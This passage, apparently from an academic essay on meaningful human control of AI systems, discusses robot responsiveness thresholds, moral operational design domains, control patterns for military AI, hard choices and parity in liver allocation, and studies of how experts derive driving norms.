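But the receptionist goes home at six. The manufacturer could say that the robot without her is a different system, and that it never claimed that system was under meaningful human control. A critic could reply that it is the same system and works badly every night. The manufacturer's argument resembles Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of Brown, and the critic's resembles McKenna's reply.

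Engineers can at least write down what they are holding fixed, including the software version, the staffing, the operators' training and the rule about who answers a call. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, also suggest a test for whether to count an operator. They hold that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority to control a system, and that their authority should not exceed their ability. If the receptionist may overrule the robot but her video arrives ten minutes late, she has the authority to control it but not the ability, so the designers should not rely on her. The test does not establish whether the hospital must employ someone at night.

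### A threshold needs a range of situations

Suppose the robot, working without the receptionist, meets 10,000 visitors. Of these, 9,990 want something ordinary, such as directions to the X-ray department, and it handles them all properly. The other 10 are in distress, and it handles 2 of them properly.

| Encounters | Number | Handled properly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,990 | 9,990 | 100% |
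| Person in distress | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,992 | 99.92% |

The robot would pass a test that required it to handle 99.9% of encounters properly, but so would a robot that ignored distress completely, which would score exactly 99.9%. Both would fail a test that required them to handle 90% of encounters with distressed people properly. Designers could also score all visitors together but count each distressed visitor as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, and the original robot would then score about 60%. All of these calculations are correct, so somebody has to choose the range of situations, the weights and the pass mark to say whether the robot is responsive enough.

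The number of cases matters too. If cases are independent, a robot that fails 10% of distressed visitors still has a 35% chance of handling the next ten properly. The chance of it handling every distressed visitor properly falls below 5% only after 29 of them. If one visitor in a thousand is distressed, that would take about 29,000 encounters, and people would be relying on the robot in the meantime.

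A hospital would therefore do better to stage some of the cases with actors, but it would then have to decide what kinds of distress they should portray. A robot might respond well to an actor who sobs and badly to one who sits silently holding a letter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the wolf classifier to give the right answer "in a great variety of possible worlds", including scenes with snow and scenes with green vegetation. Choosing that variety is fairly easy for photographs of animals, because the background should never matter. It is harder for human distress, which has no agreed list of forms.

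### The same robot in a shopping centre

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an interactive service robot in healthcare should arguably be more responsive to its user's distress than one in a commercial setting. A hospital robot moved to a shopping centre might therefore need to meet a lower standard, even with the same cameras and software.

The setting also affects which reasons are relevant. In their view, a car can be under meaningful human control even if it cannot follow the laws of armed conflict or the norms between carers and patients. This seems right, since the car will never have to fight or care for patients. The contrast between the two robots is harder to justify, because distressed people also visit shops.

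They describe healthcare as a "sensitive" domain, which could mean several things. Hospital visitors are more likely to be ill or frightened, the hospital has accepted a duty to care for its patients, and trained staff are nearby. In a shopping centre, a false alarm might bring a security guard, and customers might object to a machine that studied their faces for signs of distress. But one could argue for a higher standard in the shopping centre, because a customer who collapses there has no nurse nearby and may depend more on the robot. To defend a lower standard, the designers would have to explain what a shop owes its customers and why that is less than what a hospital owes its visitors.

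### When the same feature supports a different action

The setting can even reverse what a feature gives the robot reason to do. A woman crying at the reception desk gives it a reason to call someone, but if she is crying in a room set aside for bereaved families, that may be a reason to leave her alone.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can favour an act in one case and count for nothing, or count against it, in another. In one of his examples, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons behave the same way, and concludes that moral judgement does not depend on general principles.

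Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, have two main replies. They can say that the original description left out part of the reason to call staff, which was that the woman was crying and wanted help. This fuller reason might favour calling staff everywhere. Alternatively, they can accept holism, the view that a consideration's force as a reason can vary with the setting, and write that variation into the principle. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued that holism is compatible with principles that state when a consideration counts. An example would be "crying is a reason to call staff unless the person wants to be alone".

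If Dancy is right, designers who write norms in advance should expect even carefully qualified ones to fail somewhere. They should let staff overrule the robot and revise its norms after mistakes. If the generalists are right, a complete norm may exist, but the designers still have to find it, and the robot has to detect the conditions it mentions. A camera can detect tears more easily than a wish to be alone. Both views therefore support having ways to correct the robot, but they differ over whether the list of corrections could be complete.

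Holism also makes responsiveness harder to score. Calling staff when someone cries is right at the desk but may be wrong in the family room, so a tester cannot simply count how often the robot calls. Someone must first judge the correct response in each test case.

### The moral operational design domain

Limiting where the machine works can make such judgements manageable. Makers of automated vehicles already specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the automation is designed to function, such as certain kinds of road and weather. The human driver is responsible outside those conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a moral operational design domain, which would also state explicitly the morally relevant conditions within which a system may operate.

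They illustrate the addition with a hammer, which can injure a person but ought to be used on nails. A hammer's user can easily tell what it can do from what it ought to be used for, but the designers of a complex system have to work out what it ought to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend that designers first model the system's environment and then identify the moral reasons at stake through literature, past cases, interviews and workshops. The hospital's statement might allow the robot to guide visitors in public areas but forbid it to film in the wards or give bad news.

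Some of these limits are easy to enforce. Engineers can keep the robot out of the wards with geofencing, a virtual boundary on a map, much as aircraft software can block a pilot's command that would take the plane outside its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries to remain blurred, because people disagree about moral matters and cannot easily measure them. They therefore reject a simple yes-or-no check of whether a system is inside its domain. They want people to decide when it should depart from the stated boundaries, and to be able to rule out AI altogether in some contexts.

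Even a sharply bounded domain would leave much undecided. For an automated car, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people among the reasons the domain could contain. In automated hiring, an employer may want to reduce discrimination, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that such reasons can conflict and recommend an inclusive process for specifying the domain. But if a distressed visitor begs the hospital robot not to call anyone, her safety and her wishes may both be among the listed reasons, and the robot's designers still need a rule for which takes priority.

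Narrowing the robot's domain can also hide a poor score. If the manufacturer declares that the robot is only for visitors who are not in distress, its score rises to 100% (9,990 out of 9,990 encounters) although the robot has not improved. The exclusion would be reasonable if someone else reliably met the distressed visitors. But if the robot is alone at the entrance, it has to recognise distress to detect that a visitor is outside its domain, and it usually fails to.

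### Patterns of control

Designers can also change how people control the machine. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns of control and what each requires of the people involved.

| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
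| Real-time | One operator directs the machine as it acts | An accurate picture of the present situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | A team directs it together | A picture put together by the whole team | A Reaper drone with a pilot, sensor operator and analyst |
| Prior | Someone gives it precise instructions in advance | The ability to anticipate the morally relevant situations | A Harpy munition that searches for a specified radar |
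| Goal-based | Someone gives it a goal and it chooses the actions | Anticipation, plus an understanding of how it pursues goals | A navigation system |
| Human–machine teaming | People and machines work together and coordinate when necessary | Justified trust in the machine as a team member | Soldiers and robots searching a house |

None of these patterns is best in every setting. Poor communications, a need for radio silence, very fast events or large numbers of machines can make real-time control impossible. Control in advance avoids those problems, but it works only if the person giving the instructions can foresee what the machine will encounter. The Harpy, for example, has a maximum search time of two hours, which limits how far ahead its user has to predict. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that it is not meant for highly unpredictable places such as cities.

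This advice is more specific than the tracking condition, but it also depends on a threshold. In one example, someone programs a drone to photograph a village while avoiding its sacred buildings. If the drone encounters an unanticipated funeral procession, the person may have lost meaningful control. Read strictly, this would rule out almost all control exercised in advance, because something unexpected can always happen. A more lenient reading would require only that such surprises be unlikely, and designers would have to decide how unlikely.

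The considerations can also conflict. Suppose a defence system must intercept hypersonic missiles above a city with busy air traffic. The missiles may be too fast for real-time control, and the traffic too unpredictable for control in advance. Human–machine teaming might eventually help, but van Diggelen and colleagues thought it was not yet feasible. A government would have to do without the system or accept less control than either pattern requires. The patterns do not determine how much civilian risk would justify using it.

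Official texts similarly leave regulators, armies and manufacturers to work out how much human oversight or control is appropriate in each setting. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. In 2019, the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons acknowledged that states still had to clarify what type and degree of human–machine interaction was necessary. By 2025, the group's draft text referred to context-appropriate human judgement and control. These texts concern people's ability to oversee or direct a system, and none of them adopts the tracking condition as such.

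## What if the relevant reasons do not favour one option?

Suppose a donated liver could go to either of two patients. Patient A is sicker and will probably die first without it, while Patient B would probably live longer with it. Everyone involved accepts these facts and agrees that urgency and benefit both count and that neither patient's interests matter more. Kozlovski argues that the reasons still may not show either that one choice is better or that the two are equally good. He calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is common. If he is right, a system can respond to the relevant reasons, as the tracking condition requires, and still have no single correct choice to make.

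### Comparing reasons

Kozlovski assumes comparativism, the view that what makes a choice rational is how the reasons for and against each option compare in strength. Every comparison is made in some respect, which philosophers call the covering consideration. For example, sushi can be better than pizza in taste, but not simply better. A covering consideration can combine several criteria, as "a good use of the liver" combines urgency and benefit. Under comparativism, a rational agent simply chooses the better option or, if the options are equally good, picks one at random.

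These instructions cover every case only if, of any two options, either one is better or both are equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz denied that this is always so. His "basic belief" is that people usually have several options, any of which they could choose or pass over without acting against reason. He imagines someone choosing irrevocably between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If neither career is better, Raz thinks nobody could seriously claim that they have exactly the same value. The person has good reasons to choose either career, but those reasons don't favour one over the other.

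Raz calls such options "incommensurate", a term that is easy to confuse with two others. As Kozlovski uses the terms, options are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, and incomparable if nobody can compare them at all. Two cylinders are commensurable in volume because the formula πr²h gives both volumes in the same unit. No unit measures the justice of two immigration policies, but people can still judge that a policy that rejects applicants because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas. One option may therefore be better than another even if no common unit measures them.

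### The small-improvement test

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains a test for whether two options are equal, using an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and cares only about which is tastier.

1. The pie is neither tastier nor less tasty than the sorbet.
2. The pie is tastier with whipped cream than without it.
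3. The pie with cream is not tastier than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet.
5. Therefore, the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty.

The fourth premise holds for anything people can measure on a single scale. If two suitcases weigh the same, adding a sock to one makes it heavier than the other. Choosing between careers seems different. An extra $100 a year would make the legal career slightly better, but someone torn between law and the clarinet would probably still be torn.

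The third premise is the most doubtful, because one dessert might be tastier without the person being able to tell. Chang chose taste because people have authority over how things taste to them, so there seems to be nothing left for them to find out. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would help the war effort and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would seem no easier. Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers still attribute the difficulty to ignorance.

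The minority view is harder to dismiss in the liver case than in the dessert case. Doctors have less authority over the value of a transplant than people have over their own tastes, so their hesitation may show only that they have missed something. That would give them a reason to keep investigating, but a designer who has to write a rule this year cannot use an answer that nobody can find.

### Vagueness, incompleteness and parity

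Philosophers who accept that neither option is better, and that the two are not equal, disagree about why.

John Broome's explanation is vagueness. It may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that Alex is balder than Bobby, because "balder" could mean having fewer hairs or having a larger bare patch. "A better use of the liver" could likewise have several acceptable meanings, and patient A might come first on some of them and patient B on others. If A's prospects improve slightly, B may still come first on some of those meanings.

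Raz attributes this to incompleteness, meaning that a value may not fully define how its criteria combine. The value of a good career, for example, may include both income and creative satisfaction without fixing how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. More research into the careers being compared would not fill this gap, because the gap is in the definition of the value.

Chang rejects these explanations. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that options can be comparable even when none of the three usual relations holds between them. A fourth relation, which she calls parity, can hold instead. Options are on a par when they differ in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

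Parity cannot be represented by giving each option a single score. Let u be a function that gives every dessert a number for its tastiness. If the pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, one might try to represent both facts with equal numbers:

u(pie with cream) = u(sorbet) = u(plain pie).

But the pie is tastier with cream, so u(pie with cream) must also be greater than u(plain pie), which is a contradiction. Giving the sorbet a higher or lower number would avoid the contradiction only by making it better or worse than one of the pies. Goodman concludes that this is a limit of machine learning, because it requires an objective function that reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number.

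### Can a system recognise such a choice?

A system must detect these choices before it can treat them differently. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot detect them, because their designers build them to find the best option. An automated car's planning software typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress, then takes the path with the best total. For any two paths, therefore, either one scores higher or they tie.

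Engineers can also avoid weights by listing the options that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. But two options can both be on this list even when the choice between them is easy. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, because preventing the Holocaust provides no cake.

As a possible solution, Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring models, each with a different but permissible set of weights. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent takes it, but if their top options differ, the choice is hard. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that neither option is better when it is permissible to prefer either one.

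Suppose patient A scores 9 out of 10 for urgency and 4 for benefit, while patient B scores 4 for urgency and 9 for benefit. Suppose also that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible for urgency, with the rest going to benefit.

| Patient (urgency, benefit) | Total with urgency at 0.4 | Total with urgency at 0.5 | Total with urgency at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (4, 9) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| A (9, 4) | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
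| A with a slightly better prognosis (9, 4.5) | 6.3 | 6.75 | 7.2 |
| A with a much better prognosis (9, 6) | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |

A program that used only the middle weights would report a tie, then choose A after the slight improvement. The models in the group give different results both before and after that improvement, as they should if the choice is hard. They all select A only after the large improvement.

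The method's result depends on the range of permissible weights. If an urgency weight of 0.3 were also permissible, B would beat even the much-improved A by 7.5 to 6.9, so the choice would still count as hard. Somebody therefore has to make a moral judgement about which weights are permissible, although this is easier than finding one correct set of weights.

### Sharpening, random choice, commitment and abstention

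Once a system has detected a hard choice, its designers could have it do several things, depending partly on which explanation they accept.

If the reasons do not favour one option because the comparison is vague, designers can define it more precisely. For example, a hospital could define the better use of a liver as the one that adds the most expected years of life. Choosing this definition over other acceptable ones would be arbitrary, but everyone could know it in advance and the hospital could apply it consistently.

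Sharpening moves the hard choice from individual cases to the choice of policy. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues used historical American records to simulate hundreds of policies for allocating livers. One policy ranked patients by urgency, minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Any such policy gives a definite order of patients once its parameters are fixed. The simulations could rule out policies that did worse than another on some outcomes and no better on the rest. The remaining policies involved trade-offs, for example between fewer deaths and more equal access across regions, and the researchers left the choice among these policies to policy-makers.

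Another option is to pick at random. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts this when people face uncertainty, options they cannot compare, or a vague concept. But if two options are on a par, she thinks that how they compare never justifies tossing a coin between them. An outside consideration, such as saving time, still might. Wang is more permissive about small choices, and thinks that someone who finds neither Lisbon nor Barcelona the better holiday can just pick one, although a coin toss would be out of place for Sartre's student. This seems right about holidays, and it suggests that whether random choice is acceptable depends on the stakes as well as on how the options compare.

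A lottery has an advantage when the same kind of choice keeps coming up. If a hospital faces 100 pairs of patients like A and B, with one liver for each pair, a fixed rule favouring urgency gives every liver to the patients like A, while a lottery gives about 50 to the patients like B. Either choice may be permissible for a single pair, but a rule under which one kind of patient always loses needs a further defence.

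A program that sometimes uses a lottery could still satisfy the tracking condition, even though Kozlovski takes appropriate responsiveness to exclude random or arbitrary processes. If the program held a lottery only when the reasons left both patients eligible, it would still respond to reasons, because a large enough change in either patient's condition would end the lottery. A slight improvement in A's prognosis would not, and an inspector should not count that as a failure if the improvement did not make A the better choice.

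Chang thinks a person choosing between two options that are on a par can commit to one, putting their will behind it and so creating a new reason to choose it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives her example of choosing a partner. Harry may be on a par with Tom and Dick, but someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person to spend their life with. If they drift into life with Harry without committing, he remains on a par with the others. Chang says a machine could predict a person's commitment but could not make it for them. Wang likewise doubts that current agents can resolve hard choices by deliberating, because they would have to change their own objectives.

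People could still make a commitment and build it into a system. Goodman considers a hiring program that must treat men and women fairly. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and the employer wants to interview 48 qualified people. Interviewing 30 men and 18 women would give every qualified applicant the same 60% chance. Interviewing 24 of each would give men and women equal success rates overall, but 80% of the qualified women and only 48% of the qualified men would get an interview. Each choice meets a common definition of fairness, but the employer cannot satisfy both definitions. Goodman thinks such definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one before engineers put it into the program. The conflict alone does not establish parity, because one definition could still be better for this job. To show parity, he would need something like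 the small-improvement test.

Commitment is also less plausible when the choice affects other people. Committing to Harry shapes the chooser's own life, but a doctor's commitment to patient A does not obviously weaken B's claim to the liver. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, extends parity from one person to the many people with a stake in an AI system. These people have different interests and unequal power, so choosing between options on a par becomes political and requires them to deliberate together. Deliberation suits design norms better than private commitment does, though they may still disagree.

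Finally, the system can abstain and refer the choice to a person. Goodman argues that people should not delegate a choice to AI when the choice requires them to commit to an understanding of what matters. Chang agrees that machines should recognise hard choices and present them to people. In a Cherwell interview, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts human values, and that doing this at scale produces AI that is misaligned with those values. In *The Parity Model* (Oxford Faculty of Law), her team describes a prototype app that identifies a user's hard choices, explains the values at stake and asks what the user is willing to commit to.

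This could work well for careers, but Wang points out that referring every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of an automated car and could be dangerous. Kozlovski adds that a system that often abstained might be of little use. Abstaining also affects the outcome. A car that asks its driver whether to pass a cyclist stays behind the cyclist until the driver answers, and a donated liver deteriorates while a committee meets. Designers therefore still have to decide what happens in the meantime.

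### Normative reasons, restricted domains and the proximity scale

Kozlovski examines three proposals for meeting the tracking condition and argues that none of them deals with reasons underdetermination. Veluwenkamp's proposal to track only normative reasons does not help, because normative reasons themselves often leave a choice open. The person choosing between law and the clarinet may have excellent normative reasons for both. A moral operational design domain can exclude some reasons, but the remaining reasons may still favour neither option. A transplant program might exclude patients' wealth and fame and still have to choose between urgency and benefit.

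Kozlovski finds the proximity scale more promising. If every reason had a numerical proximity value, a system could always calculate which reason should prevail. But he objects that these values would need a unit of measurement that may not exist.

Kozlovski illustrates the difficulty with soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages, poor conditions or extended service. Commanders have ended some mutinies by negotiation and others with harsh punishment, including executions. An officer must consider what the soldiers did, the condition of the unit and the timing, and balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Engineers could assign a weight to each consideration and have a program calculate the best response. He thinks this would be absurd, because several responses may be valid and no calculation can show that one is best.

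His example probably includes some ignorance too, because a real officer would not know whether leniency would encourage another mutiny. But even if she knew that punishment would deter future mutinies and that negotiation would restore the unit's trust in her, she might find neither response better. That might remain true even if negotiation would also end the mutiny an hour sooner. A program could help her by ruling out clearly worse responses, but it could not choose between punishment and negotiation without a further rule.

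However, the charge of false measurement may not apply to the proximity scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity is "not meant to be an absolute value" and that only the relative position of reasons matters. Their scale therefore seems to be ordinal, meaning that it ranks reasons without measuring the distances between them. Their algorithm depends only on which of two conflicting reasons is more distal. Because they refer to the "most proximal" reason, Kozlovski infers that a system must measure reasons against each other. But by his own account of justice, people can rank things without a unit of measurement.

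A ranking still assumes that conflicting reasons can be put in order. Suppose the designers of the officer's program rank justice above reconciliation. The program would then recommend punishment whenever justice required it, no matter how much good would come from negotiating. If they reversed the order, it would recommend negotiation just as firmly. Either way, the program would recommend one option even though, if Kozlovski is right, the reasons do not favour either.

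Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reply that an ordering merely records a policy that people have chosen. Kozlovski notes that their acceptance of reasonable disagreement is close to Raz's basic belief. If the scale records such a policy, it is compatible with reasons underdetermination and could be useful for carrying the policy out. But the people who chose the policy could not defend it by saying that the system responds to reasons, because a system with the opposite ordering would respond to the same reasons.

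### Explaining the decision to patient B

When the relevant reasons do not favour one option, it is also harder to hold people responsible for what a system does. Kozlovski distinguishes accountability (who deserves blame) from answerability (who can explain or justify a decision). He also discusses attributability (whether a decision reflects a person's own values).

In his organ case, an AI system recommends giving a liver to patient A rather than patient B, and a doctor must answer for the recommendation. For accountability, it may be enough to show that the system did not rely on clearly bad reasons, such as a patient's race. Answerability is more difficult. If B's family asks why A got the liver, the doctor can say that A was sicker. That was a real reason to choose A, but B would have benefited more, which was a real reason to choose B. The doctor has explained why A was an acceptable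 choice, but not why the hospital chose A over B.

Kozlovski makes the same point with a meal-planning program that chooses a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". When the user questions it, the program denies that creaminess is better than sweetness or that soft fruit is better than crunchy fruit. It agrees that there were good reasons to choose the pear, but repeats that it chose the banana because bananas are creamy, and the user gives up.

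The doctor can do better by explaining how the hospital chose between two eligible patients. She might say that the hospital's published rule gives priority to the sicker patient when neither choice is better overall, or that A won a lottery. This answers the family's question without pretending that A had the stronger claim. The family can then challenge the rule or the lottery, and whoever adopted it has to defend it.

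Attributability depends on who chose between the options. Kozlovski worries that a doctor who thinks it reasonable to choose either patient will have little basis for contesting the system's recommendation, so she may accept it. The decision would then reflect the values of whoever designed the system more than her own.

To give an honest explanation, the doctor also has to know that the designers made a choice. If they set the weight of urgency at 0.6 and did not tell her that 0.4 was equally defensible, she would see only that A scored 7 and B scored 6. She would probably tell B's family, in good faith, that A had the better claim.

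## Do people who specify such requirements arrive at different norms?

Invented cases can show that one requirement allows conflicting norms, but not how often people write conflicting norms in practice. The most direct test would be to give several design teams, working independently, the tracking condition and the same facts, then compare their norms. Interviews, workshops, scoring formulas and tests of language models provide less direct evidence. Divergence in these studies does not by itself show that a requirement allowed different answers, because someone may have made a mistake, assumed different facts or answered a different question.

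### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 of the 35 specialists in automated driving they contacted about overtaking a cyclist. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. They watched a video of the scene, then answered open questions about what everyone involved would do next and why.

The experts all saw the same video, and the researchers separated their predictions of what the car would do from their opinions about what it should do. At least six experts said it should overtake the cyclist. Only one, who was also the only specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said it should stay behind.

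However, Suryana and colleagues asked for predictions, and only some of the experts volunteered recommendations. The others might have divided differently if asked for theirs. All the experts were also asked, in later questions, to rank the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker by importance, and to choose between manoeuvres. Those answers would be better evidence, but Suryana and colleagues left them for a later paper.

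Some of the experts also assumed different facts. One said British drivers may legally pass a cyclist riding below 10 miles an hour, and therefore expected the car to overtake. Two others assumed the law forbade passing and expected the driver to take over. These three might agree about how a car should treat the law and disagree only about what the law was.

One expert expected the car to stay behind because passing was risky, while another wanted it to pass because a slow car disrupts traffic and creates other risks. Better accident data might settle that disagreement, but it would be less likely to persuade the legal specialist, who thought manufacturers should keep programming cars to obey traffic rules. Those who favoured overtaking generally thought the car could break the rule when crossing the line was safe and useful. They and the legal specialist disagreed about how much the law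 should count, which the tracking condition leaves open. Their disagreement is the best evidence of underdetermination in the interviews, but it depends largely on one dissenter.

The researchers then drew three guidelines from the interviews. A car must always put safety first, it should obey the law by default, and it may depart from the law for comfort, efficiency or the environment if it remains fully safe. The legal specialist would presumably reject the third. Opinions were divided, so the researchers had to let the more common view prevail to produce one set of guidelines. The tracking condition does not require them to do that.

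### When should an app send a patient to the doctor?

In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues tested a workshop method on Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a questionnaire and measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. It may then advise the patient to rest, take medication or contact a doctor.

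Three people from the researchers' institute attended the first workshop, which lasted two hours. They discussed three short stories about the app and disagreed about smoking. One participant thought that smokers had a right to keep their habit private and that the app should not discriminate against them. Another objected that an app that ignored smoking might relieve symptoms without addressing their cause. Both had heard the same stories and description of the app, so the disagreement probably didn't come from different facts or tasks. They seem to have drawn different norms from a shared concern for patients.

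The researchers identified ten values from this discussion, including fairness, privacy and pressure on healthcare. They selected patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare for the second workshop, and used published research to divide each into measurable factors, such as pain or stress. The participants this time were a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also had COPD.

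Each participant first chose a personal top three factors. Every list included a factor related to well-being (shortness of breath, lifestyle or stress) and one related to autonomy (keeping to the treatment, having a say in decisions, or knowledge of the illness). The three participants therefore agreed about which values mattered most but differed over what those values meant for the app.

They then had to agree on a group list and place coloured chips on five-point scales to show which advice was acceptable at each level. If the factors supported different advice, they wanted the app to give the most cautious advice. They also refused to let staff shortages affect the app's advice.

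These rules seem to conflict with what the first group said. One of its members remarked that a COPD patient "shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough", and pressure on healthcare was among the ten values. Suppose one factor indicates that a patient should see a doctor, the others indicate rest, and the local clinic is full. The second group's app would send the patient to the clinic, but an app that gave weight to pressure on healthcare might recommend rest.

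The contrast is suggestive, but the first group was raising considerations, while the second was setting limits for the app's advice. Someone can think that pressure on healthcare matters without thinking it should limit a patient's care. Each group also had only three members, and Ziegfeld and colleagues present the results as illustrations of their method. They also describe the second group's final list inconsistently, including lifestyle in one place and excluding it in another. The personal lists are more informative about divergence than the group list, because the group had to reach a consensus.

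### What a scoring method has to assume

Suryana and colleagues use two methods to score a manoeuvre for the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, one with minimums and one with a weighted total. They had to choose several numbers before they could use either method to judge a manoeuvre.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight of each person in the total | One third |
| Minimum score for each person | 0.7 |
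| Rate at which scores fall beyond a limit | 0.2 per metre or per second |
| Distance at which the cyclist feels followed too closely | 8 metres |
| Time the cyclist tolerates this | 5 seconds |
| Distance at which the driver feels held up | 12 metres |
| Time the driver tolerates this | 10 seconds |

Suryana and colleagues cite studies of cyclists and drivers to support their thresholds. Such studies can help establish when cyclists become uncomfortable, but not how much discomfort is acceptable or that a cyclist's comfort should count as much as a policymaker's rule.

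Once a car passes a limit, the score is e^(−0.2*x*), where *x* is the number of metres over the line for the policymaker and the number of extra seconds of waiting for the driver. Using the same rate of 0.2 for everyone isn't neutral, because it makes a metre over the line matter as much as a second of waiting, and there is no reason why it should. Measuring distance in feet and keeping the rate at 0.2 would lower the compliance score of a car 1.75 metres over the line from 0.70 to about 0.32.

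A score falls to the minimum of 0.7 when *x* is about 1.8. The driver's minimum therefore allows less than two seconds of waiting beyond the first ten, and the policymaker's allows the car to drive in the middle of the oncoming lane. A real policymaker who had forbidden drivers to cross the line would probably want a stricter minimum.

In their simulation, a car without the minimums followed the cyclist throughout and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the minimums, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds, and the car then planned a path across the line and reached its goal in 18 seconds. Their planning software can temporarily lower the penalty for entering forbidden areas when someone's score becomes too low. This adds a further norm, because the designers could have made the driver wait longer instead of relaxing the traffic rule.

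### Where the two methods conflict

The two methods can recommend different manoeuvres even when they use the same scores. In this invented example, a car can pass the cyclist quickly or cautiously:

| Manoeuvre | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Cautious pass | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A team that added the scores with equal weights would choose the quick pass, which has the higher total. But the quick pass does not meet the policymaker's minimum of 0.7, so a team that required every minimum to be met would choose the cautious pass. Both teams could say that their car responded to all three people. They would agree about the facts and the scores, and neither would have made an arithmetical mistake. The tracking condition does not determine whether a large gain for one person can make up for a loss to another.

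The two methods also conflict because the weighted method averages each person's score over the whole manoeuvre, whereas the minimums apply at every moment. If a car scores 0.6 for compliance during 2 seconds of a 20-second manoeuvre and 1 for the rest, its average is 0.96. The violation would barely lower the weighted score, but the car would have fallen below the minimum.

Suryana and colleagues use the two methods together. In their system, a low score prompts the car to look for other paths, and the weighted total then ranks those paths. But if the total selected the quick pass, the policymaker's score would again fall below the minimum, so an engineer combining the methods would have to decide which one takes priority. The difference between the methods shows that people who share a theory, a scenario and a list of reasons can still write two different tests. Because the same five researchers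 wrote both papers, it does not show what independent teams would do.

### Other versions of meaningful human control

Calvert, who co-wrote the interview study and both scoring papers, argues in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) that attempts to apply meaningful human control appear to be diverging. His review includes Kwik's 2022 framework for autonomous weapons, which considers no people other than the operator. Calvert's own work on cars includes regulators, designers and society as well as the driver.

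These approaches could lead to conflicting requirements. Suppose a government bans attacks near a hospital after an operator has launched a weapon, and the operator wants to continue. A weapon designed to follow only its operator would continue, while one designed to respond to the whole chain of control might have to stop. But Kwik wrote about weapons and Calvert about cars, so part of the difference may come from the systems' different tasks. Calvert thinks existing frameworks are too specific to their fields for engineers to transfer them easily.

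Other apparent conflicts disappear once the facts are clear. Calvert describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for weapons. Under "boxed autonomy", a person restricts the weapon to set limits. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event, and under "supervised autonomy", people watch the weapon and intervene when necessary. A weapon that chose its own target within set limits would comply with boxed autonomy but violate denied autonomy. Amoroso and Tamburrini later proposed if–then rules that would match the type of human control to the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. Two missions could therefore require different policies under the same set of rules.

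The choice of measure can also favour a norm. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* uses a driving simulator to compare two ways of dividing control between driver and car during dangerous overtaking manoeuvres, and examines how drivers experience control and how this relates to objective measurements. An engineer who relied only on the drivers' experience might prefer a car that overtakes whenever its driver wants to, while one who used the policymaker's minimum could reject the same car even if its driver felt fully in control.

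### Language models and a shared rulebook

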